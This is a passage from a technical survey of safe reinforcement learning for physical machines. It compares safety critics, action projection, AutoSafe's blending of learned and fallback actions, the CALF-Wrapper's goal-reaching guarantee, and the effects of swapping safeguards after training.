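With the exact checker in place, both errors harm only performance. The lenient error tends to correct itself, because each rejection adds a training example where the layer is wrong. The strict error can persist, because the policy stops proposing actions between −1.20 and −0.94, so they never reach the checker, which would accept them. The engineer can fix this by running the checker on such actions without executing them.

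*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) uses a learned approximation without an exact checker. Its safety critic predicts whether a simulated four-legged robot will stay on its feet for the next H steps. The critic learns from recorded runs in which each state is labeled by whether the robot fell within that time.

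A layer then approximates the critic as linear around the proposed action p, which gives a single limit n·a ≥ c. The corrected action is

a = p + n · max(0, c − n·p)/(n·n + σ²/ρ).

This is the closed-form projection onto one limit that Dalal and colleagues used, with the term σ²/ρ added, where σ is the disagreement among five separately trained critics and ρ is 1,000. The added term prevents huge corrections where the critic's slope n is almost zero. It also makes the correction smaller when the critics disagree, which is when their prediction is least reliable. To compensate, the layer relies on the more pessimistic critics to estimate safety.

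Ju and colleagues trained the policy with PPO and a loss that pulls its proposals toward the corrected actions. They tested it with noisy actions and with stronger pushes than in training, on flat and uneven ground. The robot fell less often with this policy than with a policy that had no safeguard or one with a learned barrier function that looks one step ahead. Looking 25 steps ahead (half a second) worked best overall, while 50 steps often made the robot too cautious.

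This safety has been measured but not proven. Under strong pushes, the critic classed 8% of unsafe episodes as safe on flat ground and 18% on uneven ground. (The paper also reports accuracies of 62% and 58%, which are too low to be consistent with its error rates, so these figures are rough.) An exact checker would intervene in the cases the critic missed, but building one for a walking robot's balance is much harder than building one for a car's braking distance.

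A second version of the critic used the simulator's equations to predict the next state. It did worse under pushes, because those equations did not match the disturbed robot. In one run it predicted a sharp drop in safety that never happened, and the layer corrected actions that did not need it. This version did better, however, when action noise was very frequent.

### Blending the learned action with the fallback

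Cao, Zhao and colleagues replace the hard switch with a weighted average in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*. Their method, AutoSafe, executes

a = (1 − w)p + wf,

where p is the learned action, f is the fallback's action and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The weight depends on a safety margin m, which is 1 well inside the safe region and 0 at its edge:

w = (e^{k(1−m)} − 1)/(e^k − 1).

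The number k sets how late the fallback steps in, and the learner adjusts it between 1 and 25.

| Margin m | w for k = 1 | w for k = 5 | w for k = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The learned action receives the critic's gradient multiplied by 1 − w. Blending therefore weakens the gradient equally in all directions and removes it only when w reaches 1, whereas projection removes one direction completely. Random exploration shrinks by the same factor, so it decreases as the machine nears the edge.

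Blending a policy's action with a safe fallback can still produce an unsafe action. If the car's policy proposes +1 and the fallback is −2, equal weights give −0.5, which leads to a crash. The fallback needs a weight of at least 0.65 to prevent it. When the safe actions form separate ranges, even a blend of two safe actions can be unsafe. For the car facing a post, averaging a safe swerve to 0.5 with a safe fallback of −0.7 gives −0.1, which hits the post.

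Cao and colleagues derive a weight on the fallback action that would keep the probability of an unsafe action below a chosen level. The derivation assumes that the safety margin changes linearly between the policy's action and the fallback. If the policy's action falls short of safety by D and the fallback is safe by F, the weight is D/(D + F), where D includes an allowance for the policy's randomness. For the car without randomness, D is 2.19 m and F is 1 m, so the weight is 0.69, slightly more than necessary. But AutoSafe uses this result only as a guide to the shape of w, so the probability bound does not apply to it. Its hard guarantee comes from a trigger that sets w to 1 when the margin runs out, and from a fallback certified on a linear model of the machine.

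They compared AutoSafe with a Simplex switch that used the same fallback, with five random seeds per task.

| Task | Return, blend | Return, switch | Violations, blend | Violations, switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a pole | 478 | 385 | 0 | 0 |
| Blood glucose | −131 | −124 | 0 | 0 |
| Quadrotor | 741 | 18 | 0 | 50 |
| Quadruped | 2,015 | 1,881 | 0 | 0.2 |

The methods differed by far the most on the quadrotor. The quadruped's returns varied too much between seeds to tell the methods apart, and the switch did slightly better on glucose. The switch's 50 violations suggest that the certificate did not fully hold for the simulated quadrotor.

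AutoSafe's zero-violation results also depend on a margin. On the quadrotor and the quadruped, the trigger fired halfway to the edge of the certified region. When it fired only at the edge, AutoSafe averaged one violation on each, while the quadruped's return rose to 3,485. So these results are empirical, and the guarantee behind them is conditional.

A barrier-function projection did badly in the same study, with 877 violations on the quadrotor. Its barrier was the distance to each limit, which, as with the car, is a poor choice for position limits. The comparison is therefore little evidence of how a well-designed layer would perform.

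A further test on the cart varied the conflict between the fallback and the task. The fallback steered toward the middle of the track, while the reward favoured a point 0, 10 or 20 cm from it. When the target was offset, the intervention rate with the switch stopped falling after about 20,000 steps and the critic's error grew. With the blend, the fallback's weight kept falling. AutoSafe also trained on a physical cart without violations, running on a Raspberry Pi at 50 commands per second.

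### A fallback that guarantees progress

A machine can obey every constraint and still never finish its task. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) addresses this by combining a learned policy with a fallback that reliably reaches a goal, though perhaps slowly. Its CALF-Wrapper stores a reference value from the learned policy's critic. At each step outside the goal region, if the critic's current estimate exceeds the reference by at least ν, the learned policy acts and the estimate becomes the new reference. Otherwise the fallback normally acts, but the learned policy may still be chosen at random, with a probability that decreases over time.

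The proof bounds how many times the learned policy can act. If the critic starts at −100 and can't exceed 0, then with ν = 2 its reference can rise at most 50 times. If the random chance starts at 1 and shrinks by 1% per step, it adds at most 100 of the policy's actions on average. Both bounds are finite, so eventually only the fallback acts, and it takes the machine to the goal. If the fallback succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε from every state, the wrapper does too.

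The wrapper's proven guarantee covers reaching the goal, but not avoiding obstacles on the way. If the critic's value rises as a car speeds toward a wall, the wrapper lets the car continue. A constraint checker can run after the wrapper, and the proof still holds as long as the checker never rejects the goal-reaching fallback.

### Changing the safeguard after training

Engineers may want to train with a differentiable layer and deploy a simpler checker. Suppose a policy for the two motors that share a power supply learned to propose (2, 1) because the layer always turned this into (1, 0). A checker whose fallback switches both motors off would reject (2, 1) at every step, which would keep the supply safe but prevent the motors from ever running.

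Switching the other way, from a braking fallback to projection, can also cause trouble. A car trained with full braking as its fallback rarely came close to the wall with no distance to spare. Projection takes it to such states, where its policy has had little training. If the new safeguard is sound and the car starts inside that safeguard's safe set, the constraint still holds, but the policy may perform badly. Swapping safeguards while the car is moving is more dangerous, because the car may already be outside the new safe set.

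Ju and colleagues give this shift as a reason to filter actions during training too. *Intervention-Robust VLA* analyses it for robots that learn from demonstrations. A filter changes the robot's actions and therefore the states it visits, so demonstrations recorded without the filter may not cover those states. The paper proves that mixing in demonstrations from states closer to those visited with the filter brings the training data closer to what the robot will meet. This result is about coverage and does not establish safety or success.

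No published experiment appears to have trained a policy with one working safeguard and deployed it with another. In the closest test, Hamilton and colleagues ran docking agents with a filter the agents had not trained with, but agents that had trained with that filter did no better.

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes adding a predictive shield to a trained diabetes controller without retraining it, but warns against relying on the shield where disturbances its model omits could make its predictions wrong. An engineer who changes the safeguard therefore has to retest the policy with the new one.
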